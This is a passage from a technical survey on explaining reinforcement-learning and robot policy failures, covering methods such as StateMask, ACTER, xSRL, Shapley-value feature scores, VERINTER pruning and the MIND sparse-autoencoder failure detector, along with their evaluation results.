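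If the baseline always takes the valley road, $H$ stays at 10 until step 3, when the robot chooses the hill road and $H$ drops to 0, so step 3 accounts for the whole loss. If the baseline always charges in the yard and then takes the hill road, $H$ drops at step 2, because this baseline cannot succeed once the robot has passed the charger. If the baseline is an optimal policy, $H$ drops at step 3, the last step at which the robot could still succeed. Jain and colleagues look for the same kind of decision in their work on policy safety.

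If outcomes are random, a drop in $H$ can also be due to bad luck. When the robot in the river example takes the short route and falls in, $H$ drops from 9 to 0 even though the short route has the highest expected return. To separate the effect of the choice from chance, one has to average the change in $H$ over many outcomes of the same action. This average is $Q^b(s,a)-V^b(s)$, which is 0 for the short route if the baseline is optimal. One can estimate it with a simulator that can save and restore states, but not from a log with one outcome per state.

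### Predicting the result from recorded episodes

Even with only a log, one can look for steps associated with the result. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. A neural network first summarizes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that accounts for similarities between data points, then relates steps within an episode and across episodes. Finally, a linear formula with one weight per time step predicts the reward, and the sizes of these weights show which steps matter for the prediction.

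The basic version uses the same weights for every episode, so it suits games in which similar things happen at similar times. A related method in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts returns from video without action labels, then masks parts of the input to find critical states. Both methods find associations, which may not be causes. If a robot always runs out of power in the same tunnel, the tunnel will predict failure even if the mistake was skipping the charger.

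### Learning where random actions do no harm

A simulator makes it possible to test the effect of actions directly. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, called the mask, that decides in each state whether the agent may follow its policy. If the mask outputs 0, the agent takes its usual action. If the mask outputs 1, the agent takes a random different action. Training looks for a mask that minimizes

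$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\bar\pi)|,$$

where $\eta$ is expected return, $\bar\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi$ is the policy with the mask. A mask that never interferes would make this difference 0, so the method also requires a minimum share of random actions. A state counts as important if the mask is likely to leave the agent's action alone.

In the video game Pong, the agent's movements hardly matter while the ball flies toward the opponent, so the mask can randomize them then, but it has to leave them unchanged when the ball approaches the agent's paddle. Across ten games, the masked agents' average return differed from that of the original agents by 5.2 percent on average and by 15 percent at most. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the method to several agents that share information about their masked states.

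Because a mask is evaluated on many steps together, it can hide a step that decides the failure. Suppose the delivery robot always makes the same mistakes, and a mask randomizes all four steps. The robot then takes the valley road but turns the wrong way at the end, so its return is still 0. Since the return is unchanged, no step appears to matter, although changing step 3 alone would have made the delivery succeed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when helpful and harmful states in one episode offset each other.

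### Testing whether the steps really matter

Guo and colleagues also introduced a test for such explanations. It takes the steps that a method ranks highest, finds the longest unbroken run among them, and replays the episode up to that point. The agent then acts at random during the run and follows its policy until the end. If the run covers $l$ of $T$ steps and the final reward changes by $d$, the score is

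$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest change in the game. Lower scores are better, because they mean that a short run has a large effect. For the delivery robot, an explanation that names only step 3 scores $\log 0.25\approx -1.39$. An explanation that names steps 2 and 3 scores $\log 0.5\approx -0.69$, since it needs twice as many steps for the same change.

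Guo and colleagues found that EDGE scored better than other methods for explaining sequences in three games. Cheng and colleagues later reported that StateMask did better than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates in all ten of their games. The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable because Cheng and colleagues report theirs so that higher is better.

This comparison somewhat favors StateMask, because the test measures the effect of random actions and StateMask trains its mask on that same effect. The agents also won most of their games, so random actions mainly show which steps are necessary for success. But to understand a rare loss, an engineer needs to know which different action would have prevented it.

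### Breaking a policy is easier than repairing it

Cheng and colleagues used their explanations both to attack agents and to improve them. In the attack, they forced an agent to act at random in the 10 percent of steps ranked most important. For the repair, they replayed episodes up to the important steps and trained the policy further from there. The share of games won changed by the following number of percentage points:

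| Game | After the attack | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.90 | +1.87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, a contest between two simulated robots | −35.93 | +2.42 |
| Connect 4 | −35.37 | +2.40 |
| DouDizhu, a card game | −29.94 | +0.47 |

The Pong agent must have won at least 84.9 percent of its games before the attack, so a repair could add at most about 15 percentage points to its win rate. The repair added less than two. A random action at an important moment usually does harm, but a repair requires the right action.

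The earlier repair method by Guo and colleagues searches for that action at random. It replays each lost game ten times with random actions at five consecutive important steps and records the actions that lead to a win. The patched agent looks up these actions whenever it reaches a nearly identical state. This raised the win rate by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points in the three games. The same procedure made the Pong agent worse when some of the other methods chose the steps, because an action that wins one game can lose another that passes through a similar state.

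Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos from another robot contest and asked which of four explanation methods best matched their intuition. Of these participants, 71 percent chose StateMask for a nearly optimal agent and 59 percent chose it for a weaker agent that made more mistakes, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. The researchers did not test whether participants could find those mistakes.

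### Action sequences that would have avoided the failure

ACTER, a method by Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, gives the user alternative actions. The user first defines a failure function $F(s)$, which is 1 if state $s$ counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. A developer might choose crashes, while a passenger might include driving too fast. ACTER then takes the last $k$ actions before the failure and searches for similar sequences that avoid it, using five criteria:

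- Validity: the new sequence avoids the failure when the same random events happen again.
- Proximity: the new actions are close to the original ones.
- Sparsity: few actions change.
- Stochastic uncertainty: the sequence also avoids the failure under other random events.
- Recency: the changes come late in the sequence.

Validity is mandatory. A genetic algorithm optimizes the other four criteria together and returns several sequences, none of which is worse than another on every criterion. For the delivery robot, one result would be to charge at step 2, which changes a single action. Another would be to take the valley road and turn right, which changes two actions, but later in the episode. If the charger were sometimes occupied, the second option would also be more reliable.

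Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 crashes in a highway simulator and 62 failures to grow a tomato plant. For comparison, they selected a single important step with five other methods and tried random replacements there:

| Method for choosing the step | Crashes with a remedy | Plant failures with a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between the best and worst action | 23% | 92% |
| Agent is certain | 15% | 90% |
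| Agent is uncertain | 53% | 0% |
| Local minimum | 20% | 0% |
| Local maximum | 44% | 21% |
| ACTER, which may change several steps | 89% | 100% |

On the highway, changing an uncertain decision often prevented the crash. But the plants usually died because the agent confidently failed to harvest them in time, so searching for uncertain decisions found nothing. An engineer therefore can't use an agent's confidence as a general guide to its mistakes.

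ACTER's highway sequences also worked under 85 percent of the random conditions tested, compared with 76 percent for the best alternative. But they changed an average of 1.5 of the last five actions, while the other methods changed exactly one. Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER was also the most robust in the farming task, but their results show a robustness of 0 for every method that found a remedy. A sequence that saves one plant may therefore not work in different weather.

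### Confidence without better diagnosis

Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether these sequences help people understand crashes. They divided 60 participants into two groups and showed each group ten crashes with explanations. One group saw ACTER's alternative actions, and the other saw only which action to change. All participants then had to diagnose nine new crashes without help.

The group that had seen alternative actions identified the responsible action in 42.6 percent of cases and named a correct remedy in 17.0 percent, compared with 42.2 and 18.5 percent in the other group. Yet the group that had seen alternatives rated their explanations as more useful and more detailed, and were significantly more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying.

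The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind helped. Participants also had to predict remedies for new crashes, which is harder than a developer's task of using a remedy that ACTER has already found for a particular crash. But people who see a few such examples evidently do not learn to diagnose the policy on their own.

### Adding risk to a map of the policy

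A single episode shows little about how a policy behaves elsewhere. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) combines explanations of individual decisions with a map of the whole policy. The map groups similar states into nodes and connects them with arrows that show the agent's actions and their probabilities. Each node also includes estimates of the reward the agent can expect from there and the future cost of safety violations. xSRL learns both estimates by observing the agent, without access to the policy's internal structure.

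These risk estimates assume that the agent keeps following its own policy, whereas the shields described earlier assume the safest possible behavior. If running out of power counts as a violation, the delivery robot already has a risk of 1 at the depot, because its policy will later skip the charger and take the hill road. A high value therefore indicates that a failure is coming but not where the mistake is. Comparing the actions available at each step is more informative, since both doors at the depot have a risk of 1, but charging in the yard reduces the risk to 0.

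Shefin and colleagues tested the maps on agents that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For an agent acting normally, the map predicted 63.4 percent of its actions correctly. When an attack forced the agent to take harmful actions half the time, accuracy fell to 42.8 percent. For three agents with added safety mechanisms, accuracy was between 32 and 34 percent. The risk estimates had errors of 33 to 63 percent across the five cases. Part of the error is unavoidable because each node shows an average. If one state in a group of ten has a risk of 0.9 and the others have none, the node shows 0.09.

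The maps can also guide repairs. Shefin and colleagues attacked the agent in the states with the highest estimated risk, then added a safety policy that takes over when the risk of an action exceeds a threshold. Adding this policy made the agent much safer under the same attack and didn't require retraining the original policy.

In their user studies, 270 participants answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. Each participant saw only the estimates for individual decisions, only the plain map, or the combination:

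| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for individual decisions | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Plain map | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The map helped, but adding risk estimates made no difference for the unsafe agents, the ones whose failures need explaining. The advantage for safe agents is uncertain because the paper's separate results for the three safe agents average 64.5 percent for the plain map instead of 73.7. When asked to pick the safer of two agents, 84 percent of participants were right with the plain map and 81 percent with xSRL. As in the study by Gajcin and Dusparic, more detail did not reliably improve judgments about failures.

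### Restarting training at decisive steps

A training algorithm can use a list of decisive states even if people learn little from it. An agent that always starts at the depot may rarely reach the situations it needs to practice. *RICE* (2024) therefore starts some training episodes in critical states and others in the usual initial states. This mixture exposes the agent to more of the environment.

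*RICE* finds the critical states with a simpler version of StateMask. It adds a bonus $\alpha$ to the reward whenever the mask randomizes an action, and trains the mask with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The bonus replaces StateMask's requirement for a minimum share of random actions. This works well if random actions rarely improve on the policy, because the mask then keeps the policy's own action at steps where a random one would do harm.

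If a policy has a serious fault, the same reward can lead the mask to identify the wrong step. With a small bonus, the best mask for the delivery robot randomizes steps 1, 2 and 3. The robot then takes the valley road, turns correctly at the end and earns 10. The mask thus marks the faulty choice of road as unimportant and leaves only the final turn unrandomized, which the policy already gets right. Cheng and colleagues had tried a mask that maximizes reward and found its explanations less accurate for poorly trained policies. An engineer could avoid this problem by restarting wherever replacing a single action raises or lowers the return.

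### When no episode earns a reward

Masks and restarts both need some variation in the return. If an agent has never earned any reward, even good replacement actions may leave the return at 0, because the agent fails again later. Training has the same problem. Many algorithms update the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(G_k-\bar G)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{actions in episode }k),$$

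where $G_k$ is the return of episode $k$ and $\bar G$ is the average over $N$ episodes. This makes the actions from better-than-average episodes more likely. If every return is 0, every difference is 0 and the policy does not change, however many episodes it runs.

In the earlier example with 20 correct choices in a row, an agent that guesses succeeds about once in a million episodes. If it starts after the tenth choice, it succeeds about once in 1,024. Once it has learned the last ten choices, it can start from the beginning and guess the first ten in about another 1,024 attempts. Guessing all 20 in one search takes about 500 times as many attempts as the two shorter searches combined.

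A starting point from which the agent can succeed has to come from a successful demonstration or from someone who knows the task and can set the simulator to a later state. No explanation method can find one from the agent's failed episodes, because nothing in them distinguishes a promising state from a hopeless one. The engineer can then move the starting point earlier, a little at a time. If the agent succeeds from the tenth choice but never from the ninth, the ninth choice is the one to examine, by trying every available action there.

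## Which features does the policy's failure depend on?

After finding the decisive step of an episode, an engineer still needs to know why the policy chose the wrong action there. A policy network takes features such as speed or battery level as input, and many explanation methods score how much each feature influenced an action. These scores can mislead an engineer who wants to fix a failure, because a feature can change what the agent does without changing how the episode ends.

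### Influence on an action and influence on the return

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a car that navigates by road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right, but both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second junction the arrow points left, and a right turn takes the car off the map. The reward is −1 for every turn and +10 for arriving.

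Suppose the car follows the arrow and turns at random if it can't see one. Hiding the arrow at a single junction has these effects:

| Junction | Probability of the usual turn | Expected return from there |
|---|---|---|
| First | Falls from 1 to 0.5 | Stays at 8 |
| Second | Falls from 1 to 0.5 | Falls from 9 to 4 |

The arrow influences both turns equally, but only the second turn affects the return. Beechey and colleagues therefore separate explanations of behavior from explanations of outcomes. They score features with Shapley values, the method used earlier to divide responsibility for a risk among three bridges. A feature's score is the average change in behavior or outcome when the agent learns that feature's value.

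Explaining the agent's estimate of its return is also different from explaining its performance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses a grid where the best action is always to go north, so no feature can affect performance. Shapley values computed from $Q^*$ still give credit to the vertical position, because it helps to predict the return.

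Even a score for a feature's effect on the outcome may come from hiding the feature at only one decision. In the road-sign example, the car sees everything again after the junction where the arrow was hidden. Suppose a delivery robot passes two chargers and stops at one if its battery gauge is low. If we hide the gauge only at the first charger, the robot charges at the second. If we hide it only at the second, the robot has already charged at the first. Testing each decision separately suggests that the gauge doesn't matter, but a robot that never sees it may run out of power.

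These scores also depend on how features are hidden, because a network always needs a complete input. Filling in values from other states can create a sign that never occurs, such as a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles. *ReShap* (2026) warns that simple masking can produce such unfamiliar states and unreliable scores. Beechey and colleagues mostly average the policy's actions over the visited states that share the known values. This avoids impossible states but can give credit to a feature that the network never reads. The car visits only two junctions, so the distance identifies each junction as well as the arrow does. Both features get a score of 0.25 for the right turn, even if the network reads only the arrow.

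Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every subset of features, and 20 features have over a million subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains a model to estimate the values across whole trajectories.

### Removing a feature and checking the policy again

*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) presents VERINTER, a method that removes a feature from every decision and measures the effect on the whole episode. VERINTER needs a model of the environment, a trained policy and a safety requirement. It first uses Storm to compute the probability of meeting the requirement in the policy's induced Markov chain. It then prunes the feature by setting to zero all weights that connect it to the network's first layer. The pruned network may choose other actions and reach other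 states, so VERINTER builds a new chain and computes the probability again.

| Task | Requirement | Feature removed | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | No collision | *x* | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Freeway | Crossing the road | *px₀* | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Taxi | Finishing two jobs | Passenger's *x* coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Stock market | No bankruptcy | Selling price | 1 | 1 |

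In the avoidance task, removing *x* raises the collision risk from 0.32 to 0.75, so the policy relies on this feature to avoid collisions. But the result does not explain why the original policy had a risk of 0.32.

Pruning a feature has the same effect as telling the network that its value is always zero, and zero may be a meaningful value. The car that should brake near a wall, for example, computed $u(d)=\mathrm{relu}(d-1)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(d-2)-0.5$ from the distance $d$ and kept its speed only if $u>0$. Without $d$, the score is

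$$\mathrm{relu}(-1)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(-2)-0.5=-0.5,$$

so the car always brakes. Its collision risk drops to zero, but it never arrives anywhere. An engineer who looked only at the risk would conclude that the car is better off without a distance sensor.

### What a change in risk shows

A second paper titled *COOL-MC* applies the same procedure to a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire after about five days. The policy's inputs are the weekday, pending orders and the number of units at each age. Its probability of running out within 200 steps is 2.9 percent, compared with about 3 in ten billion for the best possible policy. If the limit were 1 percent, for example, the failure would be the policy's fault, because the best possible policy would meet that limit.

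Removing the input that counts the freshest units raised the risk of running out by over 1,048 percent, to about 33 percent. Removing the count of the next freshest units raised it by 883 percent, to about 29 percent. These increases are surprising because a policy whose inputs show no fresh units should order more and run out less often. The pruned network probably receives combinations of values that rarely occurred in training. The results show that the policy depends on these counts, but not that it uses them sensibly.

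Removing any one of three features (the oldest units, the second oldest or the weekday) lowered the risk of running out, by up to 30 percent. Such a drop is more useful for debugging a policy, since it suggests that the policy's use of the feature contributes to the failures. But removing the oldest-units feature also raised the probability of a full inventory by 37 percent, from 1.05 to about 1.4 percent. Even a 30 percent reduction leaves a 2 percent risk of running out, so none of these features accounts for most of the risk.

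Removing the pending-orders feature changed nothing. The paper suggests that the policy infers what it needs from the stock level. But in this model, every order arrives before the policy's next decision, so pending orders add little information.

A feature can also appear irrelevant because another feature carries the same information. If a car has two distance sensors and brakes when either detects a wall, removing one sensor changes nothing, but removing both causes a crash. The formally minimal feature sets described earlier account for such combinations, but they explain actions rather than risks.

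The platelet study also tested how much certain actions matter by replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6. This changed the action in 11.8 percent of the states the policy can reach, but the risk of running out only moved from 2.90 to 2.87 percent. A feature that makes the policy order 14 units instead of 6 would therefore score highly in an explanation of that action but would hardly explain a shortage. The paper concludes that the policy places these orders when it has plenty of stock. The 11.8 percent counts states, not visits, so the policy may also visit those states rarely.

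### One score from inside the network

Removing input features is less informative for a robot that acts on camera images, because a single pixel means little. Gross and Spieker also pruned connections in deeper layers and found that no layer consistently mattered most, but pruning a connection does not show what it represents. Researchers have therefore looked for meaningful quantities among a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most of this work is on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

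*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute a single failure score from these activations at each step. The training data only needs a label of success or failure for each run, not when the run went wrong. A common measure for such detectors is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On tasks left out of the detector's training, the better of two versions of *SAFE* had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

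The alarm threshold is set using successful runs and limits how many successful runs trigger false alarms. This guarantee assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which is doubtful for a new task.

In plots of one policy's activations, failing runs from different tasks fall in the same region. This helps a failure detector work on new tasks, but it also suggests why a single score may not distinguish a dropped pot from one the robot never grasped.

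### Splitting activations into named features

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong or its command to close came too early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that uses the policy's activations to try to tell which it was.

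A single activation usually mixes several quantities. MIND separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $x$ from a few of many possible directions $u_i$:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,u_i,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i(x).$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, and $\alpha_i(x)\ge 0$ is the strength of internal feature $i$. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. For the OpenVLA policy, the autoencoder represents vectors of 4,096 numbers with 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active at a time. On one group of tasks, the reconstruction misses about a fifth of the variance in the activations, so the explanation cannot include anything in that missing part.

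MIND then looks for a name for each feature in a fixed list of concepts. Some concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe decisions, such as "gripper closes next". Suppose a feature is active in 100 frames, and the gripper is about to close in 94 of those frames and in 400 frames overall. The name "gripper closes next" then has a precision of $94/100=0.94$ and a recall of $94/400\approx 0.24$. Among the names with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05, MIND picks the one with the highest recall. It then tests that name on held-out episodes that were not used to choose it. The name passes only if it meets the same minimums there and the feature is active in at least five episodes.

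The low minimum for recall matters because MIND also draws conclusions from inactive features. A feature can be named "bowl grasped" even if it is inactive in 95 percent of the frames where the robot holds the bowl, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy failed to register a grasp. On the physical robot, a simple classifier trained with labels could identify every concept from the activations, including many for which MIND found no feature.

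Researchers also disagree about how many features have a general meaning. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a 2026 study by Swann and colleagues concluded that most features of such autoencoders respond only to a few memorized episodes or scenes, and that fewer than one in 200 are general on OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues blame the way that study built its autoencoder and named its features, and report finding many general features themselves. Yet on OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features, also fewer than one in 200, had a name that held in new starting positions. The two counts are not directly comparable, because MIND does not name a general feature if its meaning is missing from the list.

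### Does the policy act through the feature?

Naming a feature after a concept shows only that the two occur together. To test whether the policy uses a decision feature, Ahmed and colleagues clamp it, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the robot runs. On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, while random changes of the same size raised it by no more than 0.08.

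On another policy, π0.5, clamping moved the arm the wrong way. Clamping a feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06. Directions that the researchers fitted using labels also pointed the wrong way, so they attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to a wrong name. An engineer still could not predict from the name alone how changing this feature would affect the robot.

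Clamping also forces a feature well beyond its normal range for a whole run, so it shows that the feature can control the arm, but not that its ordinary activity caused a particular failure. These tests all took place in simulation and covered only decisions, so they don't show whether the policy acts on a feature named "bowl grasped".

### Splitting the alarm into contributions

During a run, MIND records five numbers for each named feature: whether it is active, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switched on or off. A linear formula combines all these numbers $z_j$ into a failure score $s=w_0+\sum_j w_jz_j$, with weights learned from successful and failed runs. MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

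Because the formula is linear, the difference from the average score $\bar s$ of successful runs splits exactly into one term per number:

$$s-\bar s=\sum_j w_j(z_j-\bar z_j),$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the average of $z_j$ in successful runs. Here is the calculation for three features with invented values:

| Recent activity of | Weight | Average in successful runs | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
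| "Gripper closes next" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | $4\cdot 0.5=2.0$ |
| "Gripper near bowl" | −3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $-3\cdot(-0.4)=1.2$ |
| "Arm moves down next" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | $1\cdot(-0.2)=-0.2$ |

The contributions add up to 3.0, so if the average score is −2, the current score is 1. The two largest contributions suggest that the policy chose to close the gripper before it registered the bowl as within reach. A language model writes a short note from the ranking and a record of the features' activity.

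The split is exact for the score, but the score is only a statistical summary of past failures. If two features are always active together, weights of 4 and 0 give the same score as weights of 2 and 2, so the score could be attributed to one feature or to both. Ahmed and colleagues tested how much this matters by refitting the formula 20 times on resampled data. The concept with the largest contribution stayed among the top three in a median of 90 to 95 percent of the refits.

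A large contribution may also have no useful label. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 percent of the evidence. Another 32 percent came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which shows that something is unusual but not what went wrong.

### Detection works better than diagnosis

Ahmed and colleagues compared the named features with a detector that reads the full activation, and checked whether the note stated the right type of failure:

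| Policy and setting | AUROC, named features | AUROC, full activation | Right type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 | 15 of 48 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 | 33% |
| π0.5, robot placing a pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 | 0.74 | 3 of 8 |
| π0.5, robot stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 4 of 10 |

For π0.5 in simulation, both detectors are nearly perfect, and the difference between them is within the margin of error. The detector using the named features caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 percent of successful runs, compared with 95 and 6 percent for the one using the full activation. However, the 0.991 figure comes from a tree-based model, and MIND can split only a linear score exactly. The figure therefore shows that the named features contain enough information to detect failures, but it doesn't show that alarms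 based on a linear score are equally accurate.

Detection was much weaker on the physical robot, where the margins of error include chance performance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contain little of the failure. On a third policy, LingBot-VLA, the named features reached only 0.58 and 0.72 on two simulated tasks. The detectors saw only the opening frames on these tasks, and in one of them most failures happened later.

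The notes were poor even where detection was excellent. A fixed rule applied to the same record was right for 16 of the 48 OpenVLA failures and 4 of the 8 stove failures, so the language model added nothing. It also invented little, since 85 to 89 percent of its answers about what happened on OpenVLA matched the record. The record lacked the information needed to tell failures apart. On the stove task, features for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts where the robot never grasped it, so the notes mixed up lids that were never grasped with lids that were grasped but not placed. For the cups, the notes described at most 2 of the 8 successful attempts as normal.

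An engineer could use alarms like these to stop a robot or to select recordings for review. But the stated type of failure is wrong in more than half of the cases, so someone still has to watch the recording before deciding what to repair.

### Evidence from policies trained by reinforcement learning

Vision-language-action models learn largely by imitating demonstrations. A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns from rewards and its own mistakes, so its activations may represent other quantities, such as expected future return. We need separate evidence on whether named features remain valid in such a policy and whether they detect its failures. The pruning studies used reinforcement learning, but they removed inputs and connections without naming any internal features.

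The two approaches could be combined where a model of the environment exists. The platelet policy reaches only 5,209 states before the platelets run out or the 200 steps end. An engineer could train a sparse autoencoder on the activations in those states, name its features, set one feature to zero in every decision, and rebuild the Markov chain. The change in the probability of running out would measure that feature's effect on the failure, whereas the clamping tests mainly measured how the robot's arm moved.
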